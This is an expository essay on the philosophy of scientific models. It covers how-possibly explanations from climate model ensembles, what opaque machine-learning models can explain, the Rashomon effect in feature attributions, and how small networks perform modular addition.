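Betz and Katzav are right about what an ensemble can show by itself, but that doesn't mean scientists should never give probabilities for global temperature. The IPCC's judgement that sensitivity is probably near 3 °C rests on several kinds of evidence, and a list that merely counted 3 °C and 6 °C as possible would leave out that scientists know 3 °C is more likely. In a 2021 paper, Katzav and several colleagues discussed the view that expert judgement can justify probabilities if experts acknowledge the risks,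 but they preferred not to use probabilities. That preference is easier to defend for ice sheets and local rainfall, where there is much less evidence.

### Thirty-nine models and thirty-two

O'Reilly applies modal understanding to the CMIP5 results in the IPCC's fifth assessment. Modelling centres ran 39 models under a scenario of very high emissions and 32 under one of rapid cuts. O'Reilly holds that scientists can learn from the models' agreement how warming could come about, through increased emissions, but can't infer that the Earth will warm as projected.

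The thesis understates the warming in both scenarios. It gives an increase of 2 °C for high emissions, whereas the IPCC's figure was about 4.3 °C. It describes temperatures under rapid emissions cuts as level or slightly falling, but in the IPCC's figures the Earth warms by about another 1 °C from its 1986–2005 level before the temperature levels off.

The range of projected warming ends at 2.3 °C in the low-emissions scenario and begins at 3.2 °C in the high-emissions one, so the seven additional models in the high-emissions group can't explain the difference. The models disagree about how much the Earth will warm in each scenario, but they agree that higher emissions lead to more warming. Modal understanding requires what-if claims like this one, which the physics of greenhouse gases independently supports.

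But O'Reilly goes too far in calling the real causes of climate change unknown. The IPCC's sixth assessment attributed about 1.1 °C of warming between 1850–1900 and 2010–2019 to human activity, and almost none to the Sun and volcanoes. "The Earth warmed because of greenhouse gases" is a well-supported how-actually explanation, and it would be misleading to present it as only a possible one.

The modal reading is more useful where the causes are less certain. O'Reilly mentions 21 models that agree on increased rainfall over the equatorial Pacific under high emissions. In most models the eastern Pacific warms strongly, but observations since about 1980 show little warming there, or even cooling. Richard Seager and colleagues argued in 2019 that this mismatch arises because the models share an error that makes the simulated water along the equator too cold. If so, the agreement about rainfall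 may come from the same error. The models still show one way that rainfall could increase, and scientists can compare them with the ocean to find out what to check before relying on it.

O'Reilly also asks how ocean acidity is related to temperature. The two usually rise together because carbon dioxide raises both. But if governments cooled the Earth by reflecting sunlight while carbon dioxide emissions continued, the temperature could fall as the oceans became more acidic. Working this out requires knowing why the models agree on warming.

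### Planning with a "could"

Policymakers can already act on conclusions that all credible models support. According to the IPCC, each further 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide is likely to add between 0.27 and 0.63 °C of warming. People now emit about 40 billion tonnes a year, which would add up to 1,000 billion tonnes in about 25 years. A government doesn't need to know the exact amount of warming to conclude that cutting emissions will limit it.

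Sea level is a harder case, because much depends on ice sheets that scientists don't understand well. O'Reilly (2020) had already used ice-sheet models to illustrate the modal view in *Making Sense of Robustness Through the Modal Understanding Framework*. For very high emissions, the IPCC gives a likely rise of 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100, but adds that it can't rule out a rise approaching 2 metres. Coastal planners have to decide what to do about this larger rise, which is possible but not judged probable.

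Suppose a city can build a sea wall for a 1-metre rise for 100 million, or one for a 2-metre rise for 180 million. It can also build the lower wall on wider foundations for 115 million and raise it later for another 70 million. If the city builds the ordinary low wall and the sea rises by 2 metres, it will have to replace that wall with the high one.

| Choice | Total cost if the sea rises 1 metre | Total cost if it rises 2 metres |
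|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 | 280 |
| High wall | 180 | 180 |
| Low wall on wide foundations | 115 | 185 |

The wide foundations cost at most 15 million more than the best choice, whereas the low wall may cost 100 million more and the high wall 80 million more. A planner can see this without any probabilities, just by accepting that both outcomes are possible and knowing what each would cost.

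A planner who instead wants the lowest expected cost should pay for the wide foundations only if the chance of a 2-metre rise is above about 14 per cent (15/110). This planner needs to know only whether the probability is above or below that figure, but a list of possibilities doesn't include that information. The first planner's problem is that a city can't prepare for everything scientists have failed to rule out. Before spending money on a possibility, that planner should ask whether anyone has shown how the ice could melt that fast, or whether the possibility is on the list only because nobody has shown that the ice couldn't.

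## Can an opaque machine-learning model show how something could happen?

A scientist who wants to know how an ice sheet could melt quickly can build a model from the physics of heat and flowing ice, then find out which part of the physics produced the result. The makers of a machine-learning model instead collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match them, without anyone writing down how the phenomenon works. The finished model may predict very well even if nobody can say why it produces its results.

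Philosophers have mostly discussed deep neural networks, which pass numbers through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed curve to the sum. For example, with inputs of 0.8 and 0.3 and weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 1.3. A common S-shaped curve turns this into 0.79, which goes on to the next layer. The modeller chooses the curve, the number of layers and the number of units, but not the weights. These usually start at random values, and training changes them in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. A large network can have hundreds of millions of weights.

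### What is hidden?

A process is opaque if its users cannot know or understand why it yields its results. Verreault-Julien separates opacity due to the user from opacity due to the process, just as someone may fail to see through a window because they are short-sighted or because there is a film on the glass. A course in statistics may help with the first kind, but deep networks also have the second.

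In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency, and a program that multiplies the whole numbers from 1 to 5 can illustrate them:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, in this case repeated multiplication.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out. One program may keep a running product, which goes 1, 2, 6, 24, 120. Another may work down from 5 to 1 before it multiplies anything.
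- Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, including what the hardware and the data did. A damaged file can spoil one run of a program that everyone understands.

A person can have any of these without the others. The owner of a network can usually read its code and print out every weight, but typically lacks a description, in terms a person can use, of how the trained network gets from a photograph to the answer "wolf".

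### Sullivan's argument

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argued that people blame opacity too much when a neural network fails to help them understand the world. She compares such networks to Schelling's model of segregation, which people have run in many programming languages and with coins on a checkerboard. Nobody needs to follow each coin's moves to learn from the model. At first, it couldn't explain why real cities are segregated, because there was no evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours drive their moves. Tests in the early 1990s provided limited evidence that they do.

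Sullivan calls a lack of evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon "link uncertainty". While this uncertainty is high, the model can offer only a how-possibly explanation. As this uncertainty falls, the same model can help to explain what actually happens, even if its inner workings remain obscure.

Sullivan accepts that a model can be too opaque to explain anything, as Schelling's would be if all anyone knew was that a mixed board goes in and a divided board comes out. She thinks neural networks are less opaque than that, because their makers know how they trained and tested them and can find out roughly which inputs matter most.

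Sullivan supports her argument by comparing three networks that are about equally opaque. Andre Esteva and colleagues published one of them in 2017. It distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and they reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. Sullivan thinks the network can help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, but only for white patients, because most of the training pictures showed white skin.

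The second network, Deep Patient, predicts disease from medical records. Its makers trained it on about 700,000 patients and tested its predictions for 78 conditions on 76,214 of them. It was 15 per cent more accurate than its competitors and did well even on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said of such models that "we don't know how they work". The network had unexpected trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. If that is right, some of the network's other predictions depend on what doctors had already suspected, and link uncertainty is considerable.

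In the third case, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a network on dating-site photographs of white Americans. Given five pictures each of a gay person and a straight person of the same sex, it identified the gay person in 91 per cent of pairs of men and 83 per cent of pairs of women. Wang and Kosinski took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones, and other research counts against the theory. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the origins of sexual orientation from the network's accurate predictions.

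The three cases show that, among equally opaque models, an accurate one may not provide understanding. They are less convincing as examples of how-possibly explanation. Sullivan says that Deep Patient explains how it is possible to predict schizophrenia from medical records alone, but this doesn't tell a doctor how schizophrenia could arise. An answer to that question would have the form "possibly (p because q)", where p is the onset of the illness, and the network's forecast doesn't supply a q.

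### Wolves in the snow

In a 2016 demonstration, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. It was accurate on the test photographs, but its answers depended on whether there was snow in the background.

Suppose that 90 of 100 wolf pictures show snow and only 10 of 100 husky pictures do. A classifier that answers "wolf" whenever there is snow gets 180 of the 200 right. On pictures taken in summer, it calls every animal a husky. More test pictures from the original collection would not have revealed this fault, because snow is good evidence of a wolf in that collection. But it would be a mistake to infer that removing the snow would make a wolf a husky.

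McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this kind of problem is widespread. Many incompatible mechanisms can produce nearly the same relationships in the available data, so a model's success at prediction is weak evidence that it captures the right mechanism.

The wolf case also raises a difficulty for Sullivan. People know what wolves look like, so the link between appearance and species is at least as well supported as the link between a mole's appearance and cancer. But that support doesn't help if the classifier's answers depend on something other than the animal's appearance. A melanoma network could have the same fault if, for example, doctors tended to put a ruler beside the moles that worried them and the network's answers came to depend on the ruler.

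Sullivan is aware of the snow problem and recommends checking for such faults with saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affected the output. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* treats this as an internal problem of opacity. Anyone who extracts a what-if claim from a network has to check both that the network really works that way and that the claim is true of the world. Sullivan adds that the evidence should be stronger when an error could do more harm, as with claims that sexual orientation shows in the face. These requirements make her position easier to defend, but they also mean that outside evidence isn't enough, because users must know at least which features the network's answers depend on.

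### A regularity without a mechanism

Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that machine-learning models in science work like highly idealized toy models, such as Schelling's. Jensen (2026) rejects the comparison in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* and considers machine-learning models closer to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity in observations without explaining what produces it.

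A classic example comes from the Swiss schoolteacher Johann Balmer, who found in 1885 that the visible wavelengths of light from hydrogen fit the formula

364.5 × n²/(n² − 4) nanometres.

For n = 3, 4 and 5, the formula gives 656.1, 486.0 and 433.9 nanometres, all within a fraction of a nanometre of the measured values. Physicists had no good explanation for why it worked until Niels Bohr published his model of the atom in 1913.

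Balmer's formula had little link uncertainty in Sullivan's sense, since measurements supported it directly. But physicists did not know the causal mechanism behind the regularity. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty and thinks users of machine learning face it too. Schelling's model had a clear mechanism but hardly any evidence that it operated in cities, so outside evidence was the right remedy. More measurements of hydrogen, by contrast, would have made Balmer's formula more certain without making it an explanation, even a possible one.

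Jensen concludes that Sullivan expects these models to explain too much. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine-learning models with phenomenological models. They find that people can build machine-learning models while mostly ignoring the theories of the relevant field.

The comparison with Balmer's formula fits Deep Patient well. If anything, it makes the network seem more useful to a theorist than it is, because Balmer's formula is short enough for a physicist to see what a theory of the atom would have to yield, while a list of several million weights is much harder to use in this way.

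### Does the network contain an explanation?

Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart had already objected that Sullivan's examples provide at most objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a subject are connected. Someone can have this without understanding why anything happens. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), Beisbart develops the objection by asking what a scientist understands after training a network and using it to make one correct prediction.

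Beisbart's example is the weather. In 2021 Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained 32 networks to predict four quantities, such as the air temperature two metres above the ground, across the whole globe. They used almost no meteorology, but the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, and later networks have done better than such models. Beisbart rewrites a forecast of this kind as an argument:

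1. The temperature, pressure and so on now have certain values.
2. Their later values depend on the present ones in the way the network calculates.
3. So they will later have the values in the forecast.

The second premise is only that the network gets the weather right. For a conventional model, the corresponding premise can be divided into laws of fluid motion, which also explain how water flows through a pipe. The premise about the network might also be divisible into laws or causes, but the scientist doesn't know whether it is.

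Beisbart thinks that to understand why it will rain, a scientist must have an explanation, have good reason to accept it, and be able to use it to work out what would happen if things were different. Someone who knows only that the network is reliable does not have an explanation. Reducing link uncertainty does not necessarily help, because strong evidence that a network tracks a correlation does not show that the network contains an explanation.

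Some networks contain an explanation. Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had designed it to represent forces between pairs of bodies and built in two of Newton's other laws. Beisbart describes this as "explanation in, explanation out".

Scientists can also learn about causes by running a trained model with different inputs. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger used a machine-learning model that reproduced global warming only when its input included the effect of human activity, much like the climate simulations that Lloyd compared. Beisbart accepts that such a comparison can identify a partial cause, as long as no other cause changes along with the input. Medical records often don't meet this condition. A model may predict a higher risk for a patient whose doctor ordered a scan, but cancelling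 the scan wouldn't make the patient healthier, because the doctor ordered it in response to symptoms that may not be in the record.

Beisbart is mainly concerned with how-actually explanations. A how-possibly explanation is easier to get from a network in one respect, since the q in "p because q" need not be true. But someone still has to state q, and if nobody can say what the network's prediction depends on, there is no claim whose possibility anyone could assess.

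### Why are tigers orange?

Scientists can still use an opaque network in a how-possibly explanation if the "because" part of the explanation comes from another source. Verreault-Julien's most detailed case, about animal colours, is an example.

A standard digital colour mixes red, green and blue, each at one of 256 levels, which makes 16,777,216 possible colours. Showing a volunteer each one for five seconds would take more than two and a half years without a break. In 2019 John Fennell and colleagues instead timed how quickly people found spheres of randomly chosen colours in two simulated environments, a temperate forest and a semi-arid desert. They also processed the images to imitate the vision of dichromats, which have two colour channels instead of our three. Most mammals other than humans are dichromats and can't tell red from green. The researchers then trained a network on the results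 and used it to estimate the detection time for every colour.

To check the estimates, the researchers tested people on 25 colours that were easy, intermediate or hard to find. The results were consistent with the network's predictions for both kinds of vision.

A dark olive was close to the best colour for hiding in the forest, so it is puzzling that tigers are orange. Fennell and colleagues suggested that orange looks green to a tiger's prey, which are dichromats, and that tigers are therefore under little pressure to evolve a green coat. In Verreault-Julien's form, the explanation is "It is possible that tigers are orange because orange fur hides them very well from dichromats."

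The network supplies only the detection times. The other premises, that the prey are dichromats and that natural selection favours hunters that are hard to see, come from biology. A table of measured times for all 16,777,216 colours would support the explanation at least as well, even though it would contain no mechanism. The network's opacity therefore matters only as a reason to doubt its detection times.

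The check on 25 colours removes some of this doubt. If they had been a random sample and all the predictions had been right, the network could still have been wrong about up to 11 per cent of the colours, at the 95 per cent confidence level. However, similar colours should take similar times to find, so a correct prediction for one colour is also evidence about colours like it.

This remains a how-possibly explanation for reasons unrelated to the network. People looking at altered images may not react as deer do. A rival explanation is that mammals don't make green pigment, so tigers might be orange even if their prey could tell orange from green. Brandon divides a complete explanation of an adaptation into five parts. The study contributes to the ecological part, but not to those covering the trait's history or its inheritance.

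### Three rescues

Verreault-Julien worries that an opaque process may produce how-possibly explanations too easily. If a simulation reproduces a phenomenon and nobody knows why, either the supposed cause or a flaw in the program may have produced it. Ignorance alone can leave many explanations open, so something else must make the ones from an opaque process worth having, and Verreault-Julien proposes three candidates.

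The tiger study illustrates functional transparency. The network's users know roughly what it does, partly because the problem is simple and partly because of the check on 25 colours. Verreault-Julien thinks this check played a similar role to an explanation method, because it helped show that the network had picked up features that really affect detection.

A check on outputs is weaker than that, however. It shows that the answers are right but not what they depend on, and the wolf classifier also passed its test. The experiment's design gave better protection, because only the colour of the sphere changed between pictures of the same environment. The network's answers therefore couldn't depend on something like the snow in the wolf pictures. This approach works when there are few inputs and the experimenters control them. It is much harder to apply to Deep Patient, whose inputs reflect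 the habits of the doctors who wrote the records.

Another defense of opaque models changes the meaning of "possibly". Neuroscientists have suggested that deep networks could explain how the brain recognizes objects, since some networks predict brain activity fairly well, though they don't know how these networks turn a picture into an answer. But mathematicians have proved that a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes. If such a function can describe what the brain does, it is mathematically possible for a network to do approximately the same.

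A simple case shows why this is true. A unit with a very large weight acts like a switch that jumps from 0 to 1 at a certain input. Subtracting one switch from another leaves a block, which is 1 over a short stretch and 0 elsewhere. A hundred blocks added together reproduce the curve x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, if each block is a hundredth wide and as tall as the curve is at the block's middle.

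This defence is weak because the same construction would work for any other continuous curve. The theorem implies that some network could approximate whatever function the brain computes, but so could a long enough table of inputs and outputs. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that the brain works like a network, and it was already true before anyone trained one. Verreault-Julien accepts that mathematical possibility is only a first step towards causal possibility. Comparing a network's inner layers with brain recordings is a more promising step, because in neuroscience, unlike in medicine or meteorology, the network itself might resemble the mechanism.

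The remaining defense is that a candidate explanation is worth pursuing. Verreault-Julien's example is AlphaFold, a neural network from DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Measuring a shape by experiment is slow and expensive. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, DeepMind released predicted shapes for several of the virus's proteins, including Nsp6. Researchers had noticed that two drugs, haloperidol and dextromethorphan, seemed to have opposite effects on the virus, although both act on the same receptors in human cells. Haloperidol seemed to reduce production of the virus, and dextromethorphan seemed to increase it. Another group simulated how the drugs interact with the predicted shape of Nsp6 and concluded that the protein binds them differently, which might explain the opposite effects.

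As with the tiger, the network supplied one fact, and the explanation came from other science. The explanation also gave researchers a next step, which was to measure the shape and the binding. For a different protein, Nsp2, researchers combined AlphaFold's prediction with electron microscope measurements to obtain a complete structure, which suggested why some variants of the virus were more virulent.

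Verreault-Julien infers that AlphaFold's results are worth pursuing partly from scientists' enthusiasm and how much they spend on following them up. This is weak evidence, because scientists have also been enthusiastic about ideas that failed. AlphaFold's record is a better reason. It beat its competitors by a wide margin in a contest to predict protein shapes, and its predictions come with confidence scores. But a good record is a reason to think that a predicted shape is probably right. An opaque result without such a record would be much less worth pursuing, so this defense of opaque models depends on reliability more than it first appears to.

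### What is explaining a black box for?

If a network's prediction doesn't come with an explanation, scientists can try to get one using methods from explainable AI, such as saliency maps. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* (2025), Boge distinguishes the immediate aim of these methods, which is to explain some aspect of a model to someone, from their ultimate aim, which depends on where people use them.

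In medicine, the ultimate aim of explaining a model may be to save lives. At one conference, a speaker asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon with a 15 per cent risk of death and a robot with a 2 per cent risk whose workings nobody knew. All but one chose the human. Explaining how the robot works could save lives just by persuading patients to accept it. When a company uses a network to rank job applicants, the ultimate aim may be to establish who is responsible for an unfair rejection. In science, Boge argues, the ultimate aim is to understand the phenomena, and explaining the network is only a means to that.

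Boge describes three ways to reach this aim. One is to work directly from a network's predictions, as Sullivan suggests, but Boge agrees with Räz and Beisbart that this usually gives much weaker understanding than an explanation would. Another is to study how the network makes its predictions and find a new way to approach the subject, for instance by discovering that it depends on an overlooked feature. Boge and Mosig add that the outputs of explanation methods should be testable. If a method's output indicates that a classification depends on snow, someone can paint out the snow and see whether the classification changes.

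Boge thinks the most promising way is to build a separate model that matches the network's predictions and also explains them. Physicists have begun to do this with symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces what a network has learned. Such a formula may still be only as informative as Balmer's, and someone then has to find a mechanism that yields it, as Bohr did. The trials Boge cites used data that physicists already understood well, and he warns that the method may be significantly harder to apply to data they don't understand.

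## What does agreement among many trained models show?

A short formula that reproduces one network's predictions describes only that network. A second network trained on the same data may predict equally well but yield a different formula. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of the same crime.

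In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found the effect in loan data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. The data contain 23 facts about each borrower's credit history, and the models predict who will default. The researchers measured how much a model relies on one fact by shuffling that fact's values among the borrowers and recording how much the model's error grew.

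| Model | Accuracy | Error growth: outside risk score | Error growth: recent credit inquiries | Error growth: share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 74% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The models are about equally accurate, but none of the three facts is very important in all of them. Someone who trained only the boosted trees would think the outside risk score mattered most, while someone who trained only the logistic regression would hardly notice it. The models may still use much of the same information, because a risk score is calculated from a borrower's credit history.

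### Which models are equally good?

Let F be the class of models under consideration, L(f, D) the error of model f on the data D, and L* the smallest error that any model in F achieves. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set contains every f in F for which

L(f, D) ≤ L* + ε.

The set therefore depends on the class, the measure of error and the tolerance, all of which the researcher chooses. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, reviewed 80 papers and found this definition too narrow, because developers also make choices when they collect data and decide how to judge a model. On their definition, two models belong to the same set if they differ by no more than a chosen margin on every measure of performance. This covers more cases but makes it unclear where a set ends. With a margin of 3 points, a model with 82 per cent accuracy belongs with a model at 80 per cent and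 with one at 84, but those two don't belong with each other.

Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, distinguishes three kinds of cause:

- Statistical causes are small samples and noise. A straight line and a curve may fit 30 scattered points equally well, while 3,000 points would show which is better. More data removes this kind of multiplicity.
- Structural causes lie in the problem itself. The error may have several equally low minimum points, or nobody may have recorded a variable that matters. More data of the same kind doesn't help, so researchers need experiments, new measurements or further assumptions.
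- Procedural causes are the modellers' own methods, such as starting from random weights, stopping the training early or allowing only small decision trees. Better algorithms or a wider class of models could reduce this multiplicity, but more data alone need not.

A barometer illustrates a structural cause. Once we know the air pressure, the barometer's reading doesn't help us predict storms any better. Records with this pattern fit the true account, in which pressure moves the needle and also brings storms. They fit a false account equally well, in which the needle changes the pressure, which then brings storms. Pushing the needle could cause a storm only in the false account, but no number of further readings could distinguish the two.

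### Tickets, people and coats

A theatre wants to predict how many coats its cloakroom will receive. On every night so far, everyone with a ticket has come and handed in one coat. Let x₁ be the number of tickets sold and x₂ the number of people who come, both in hundreds. The two inputs are always equal, and the number of coats, y, equals either of them. Every model of the form

w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

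then predicts perfectly, whatever w is.

A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to a model's output. On a night when both inputs are 1, the tickets contribute w and the people contribute 1 − w. Since w can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the attribution to tickets. The models share only the sum of their two weights, which is always 1. This agreement implies that 100 more tickets and 100 more people together mean 100 more coats.

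Suppose the theatre sells 100 tickets and a storm keeps everyone at home. Then x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the prediction is w, and models with w between 0 and 1 predict anywhere from 0 to 100 coats. Models with w outside this range also fit the records. For example, 2x₁ − x₂ is right about every earlier night but predicts 200 coats for this one.

The theatre can learn from the models' disagreement that its records don't settle which input matters, and that evidence from a night when the two inputs differ would settle it. It can't learn either of these things from the models' agreement about ordinary nights.

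Each value of w describes a dependence consistent with the records, so each is epistemically possible for someone who knows only the records. But people who stay at home don't hand in coats, and anyone who knows this can reject every model except the one with w = 0. A model's membership in the Rashomon set is therefore no evidence that the world could work the way the model does.

Agreement about w could also be misleading. Many modellers discourage large weights by adding a small penalty, such as a multiple of the sum of their squares. Among the models that predict perfectly, w² + (1 − w)² is smallest when w is 0.5. Ten modellers who use this penalty will therefore agree, wrongly, that tickets deserve half the credit. Training that starts both weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps has the same result, because equal inputs always lead to equal adjustments. The models agree because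 they share a method, so they do not independently confirm the result.

When one input is an exact copy of another, more nights of the same kind don't help identify the right weights. One of Parikh's examples is milder, with two inputs correlated at about 0.99. Enough data will then identify the weights, but it takes about 50 times as much as with uncorrelated inputs, because 1/(1 − 0.99²) is about 50.

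Even unlimited data may leave the wrong model in the Rashomon set. If both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, their difference has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. A model that uses only the tickets then has a mean squared error of 0.02, however many nights the theatre records. If the tolerance is 0.02 or more, this model stays in the set. So more data removes statistical multiplicity completely only if the researcher also reduces the tolerance.

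### Ten models and a known answer

Researchers often use SHAP or LIME to compute attributions for models too complicated to read. In SHAP, an input's attribution is the average change in the prediction when its value is added to those already known, taken over all combinations of the other inputs. LIME makes small changes to the inputs of a single case and fits a simple linear formula to the model's predictions.

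*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that used these methods. In 42.5 per cent of them, the researchers treated the scores as evidence about the world, for example about what makes customers leave, and not just about the model. The proportion was 16.1 per cent in leading journals.

Wang and colleagues tested whether this is safe on 81 simulated datasets, where they knew exactly how each outcome depended on the inputs. They varied the number of inputs, the correlation between two of them, and the number of curved and combined effects. At the highest correlation setting, one input is an exact copy of another, so 27 of the 81 datasets contain the theatre's problem.

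They took the ten best models for each dataset, all within 3 percentage points of the best one's accuracy. In one dataset with 20 inputs, the same input ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. They then averaged the ten models' attributions and checked the averages against the known process for strength (whether they ranked the inputs correctly by importance) and direction (whether an input's score rose when increasing that input really raised the outcome).

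With averaging, some datasets still yielded badly wrong explanations. It is unclear whether averaging helped. The main text reports that it improved SHAP's results on direction, but the appendix reports that it made them significantly worse and improved only LIME's results on strength. The theatre example shows why an average is unreliable, because ten weights spread evenly between 0 and 1 average 0.5, which is correct only if the true weight is 0.5.

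The amount of agreement was more useful than the average. For each dataset, Wang and colleagues measured how similarly the ten models ranked the inputs and how often they made the same predictions. The table gives each measure's correlation with the correctness of the attributions.

| What the attributions should get right | Agreement in rankings | Agreement in predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, SHAP | 0.79 | 0.09 |
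| Strength, LIME | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Direction, SHAP | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Direction, LIME | 0.22 | 0.13 |

When equally accurate models ranked the inputs alike, the ranking was usually close to the true one. Agreement in predictions was almost useless for judging strength. The theatre example would lead us to expect this, since its models all made the same predictions. Neither kind of agreement helped much with direction, since a correlation of 0.33 leaves about nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

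These conditions were favourable because the models came from several families and had access to every input that mattered. In a real study, an unrecorded variable could bias all ten models in the same way, and they would still agree. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using attributions to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study in which researchers used SHAP to find factors that might help restaurants survive, then estimated the effects of those factors with a causal inference method.

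### Does the explanation method create the agreement?

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) trained 85 models on Californian house prices and another 85 on ratings of red wine. They kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15 per cent of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. Almost every pair of models relied most on the same input according to LIME, but 10 to 12 per cent of the comparisons differed according to SHAP.

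One input may dominate in these data, or LIME's simple formulas may fail to capture differences between the models. Spieker and colleagues do not determine which. The models were also less varied than one might expect from their number, since all 16 for house prices were versions of boosted trees.

The disagreements were also suspect. If SHAP ranks different inputs as most important for two models, each model should respond more strongly to the input ranked first for it than the other model does. This was not so in 76 per cent of such cases for houses and 66 per cent for wine. Both agreement and disagreement can therefore come from the explanation method.

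Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose criteria for dealing with this, drawing on Levins. They call the first explanatory robustness. Different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation of the same model or prediction, and different explanations of different ones. Their other criterion, explanation method robustness, applies to each method separately. Let z and z′ be two cases, each consisting of an input and the model's output, and let X(z) be the method's explanation of z. With suitable measures of distance d and d′, the method should meet two conditions:

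- if d′(z, z′) < ε, then d(X(z), X(z′)) < δ;
- if d′(z, z′) > ε′, then d(X(z), X(z′)) > δ′.

The Greek letters are tolerances that depend on the context. Similar cases should get similar explanations, and clearly different cases should get different ones, although Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions to the second condition. Without the second condition, a method that gave the same explanation every time would pass.

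Some real methods come close to doing this. Several kinds of saliency map look strikingly similar for a trained network and one with random weights. Other maps fail the first condition because adding a constant to all the inputs changes them, even if the network's prediction stays the same. Schuster and Boge would check each method against the criteria before comparing it with others, since unreliable methods may agree by chance. They regard the criteria as necessary but not sufficient, and nobody yet knows how often explanations that meet them are correct.

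The criteria concern whether an explanation is right about a model. Suppose one of the theatre's models has w = 0.3 and every method consistently gives tickets 30 per cent of the credit. This explanation meets both criteria and describes the model correctly, but it is wrong about the coats. To learn about the coats, the theatre would have to compare different models as well as different methods.

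### When does it matter?

Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that robust explanations matter to the extent that people want to learn about real patterns in the world. Scientists looking for hypotheses want this, and so do developers trying to improve a model by finding out what its predictions ought to depend on. An engineer checking a program for mistakes, however, may need to understand only that program. Hancox-Li counts an explanation as robust if several at least partly independent ways of producing explanations lead to the same one, so the Rashomon effect is a failure of robustness.

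In one example, Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin found that, among similarly accurate models of criminal reoffending, those that relied less on criminal history relied more on race. Hancox-Li warns that an organization could choose whichever model has the most acceptable explanation. People affected by its decisions would receive a correct description of that model without learning that equally good models have different explanations. In one experiment, participants found explanations of a bail model much more acceptable when they left out race and gender, although all the explanations matched the model's predictions about equally well.

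Hancox-Li also considers the objection that agreement among models is no substitute for observation, and thinks it less serious for machine learning because these models are built from data. That answers only part of the objection, because the models in a Rashomon set are usually built from the same data. If arrest records reflect where the police patrol as well as where people commit crimes, every model trained on those records will have the same bias.

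Ganesh and colleagues offer a way to judge how independent the models are. They distinguish choices that developers make for a known effect, choices that follow convention, and arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start training. Conventional choices can make models from different developers behave alike. Retraining a network from 100 random starts changes only an arbitrary choice, so agreement among the 100 results is no evidence that different conventional choices would have given the same result.

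### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks that give the same answers for the same inputs may work differently inside. The best-studied example is modular addition, in which counting starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 5 + 9 is 2.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues examined small networks trained to add in this way on a clock with 59 numbers. The networks placed the numbers around circles and appeared to use two algorithms. One, called Clock, adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 5 is at 150 degrees and 9 is at 270. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

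The Pizza algorithm instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 5 and 9 lies in the direction of 7, as does the midpoint of 6 and 8, while the midpoint of 3 and 11 lies in the direction of 1. These pairs all add up to 2 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on the line between 1 and 7. Each possible sum has its own line, like a cut through a pizza. The method fails for numbers opposite each other, because their midpoint is always the centre of the clock. For example, 4 and 10 have the same midpoint as 5 and 11, although their sums differ. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair far apart on one circle was closer together on another.

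A network using Pizza favors the right answer less strongly when the two numbers are nearly opposite on its circles, whereas Clock works equally well for all pairs. Whether a network learned Pizza or Clock depended on details of its architecture, especially whether it had a component that made it easy to multiply quantities computed from the two inputs. Some networks ran several algorithms side by side.

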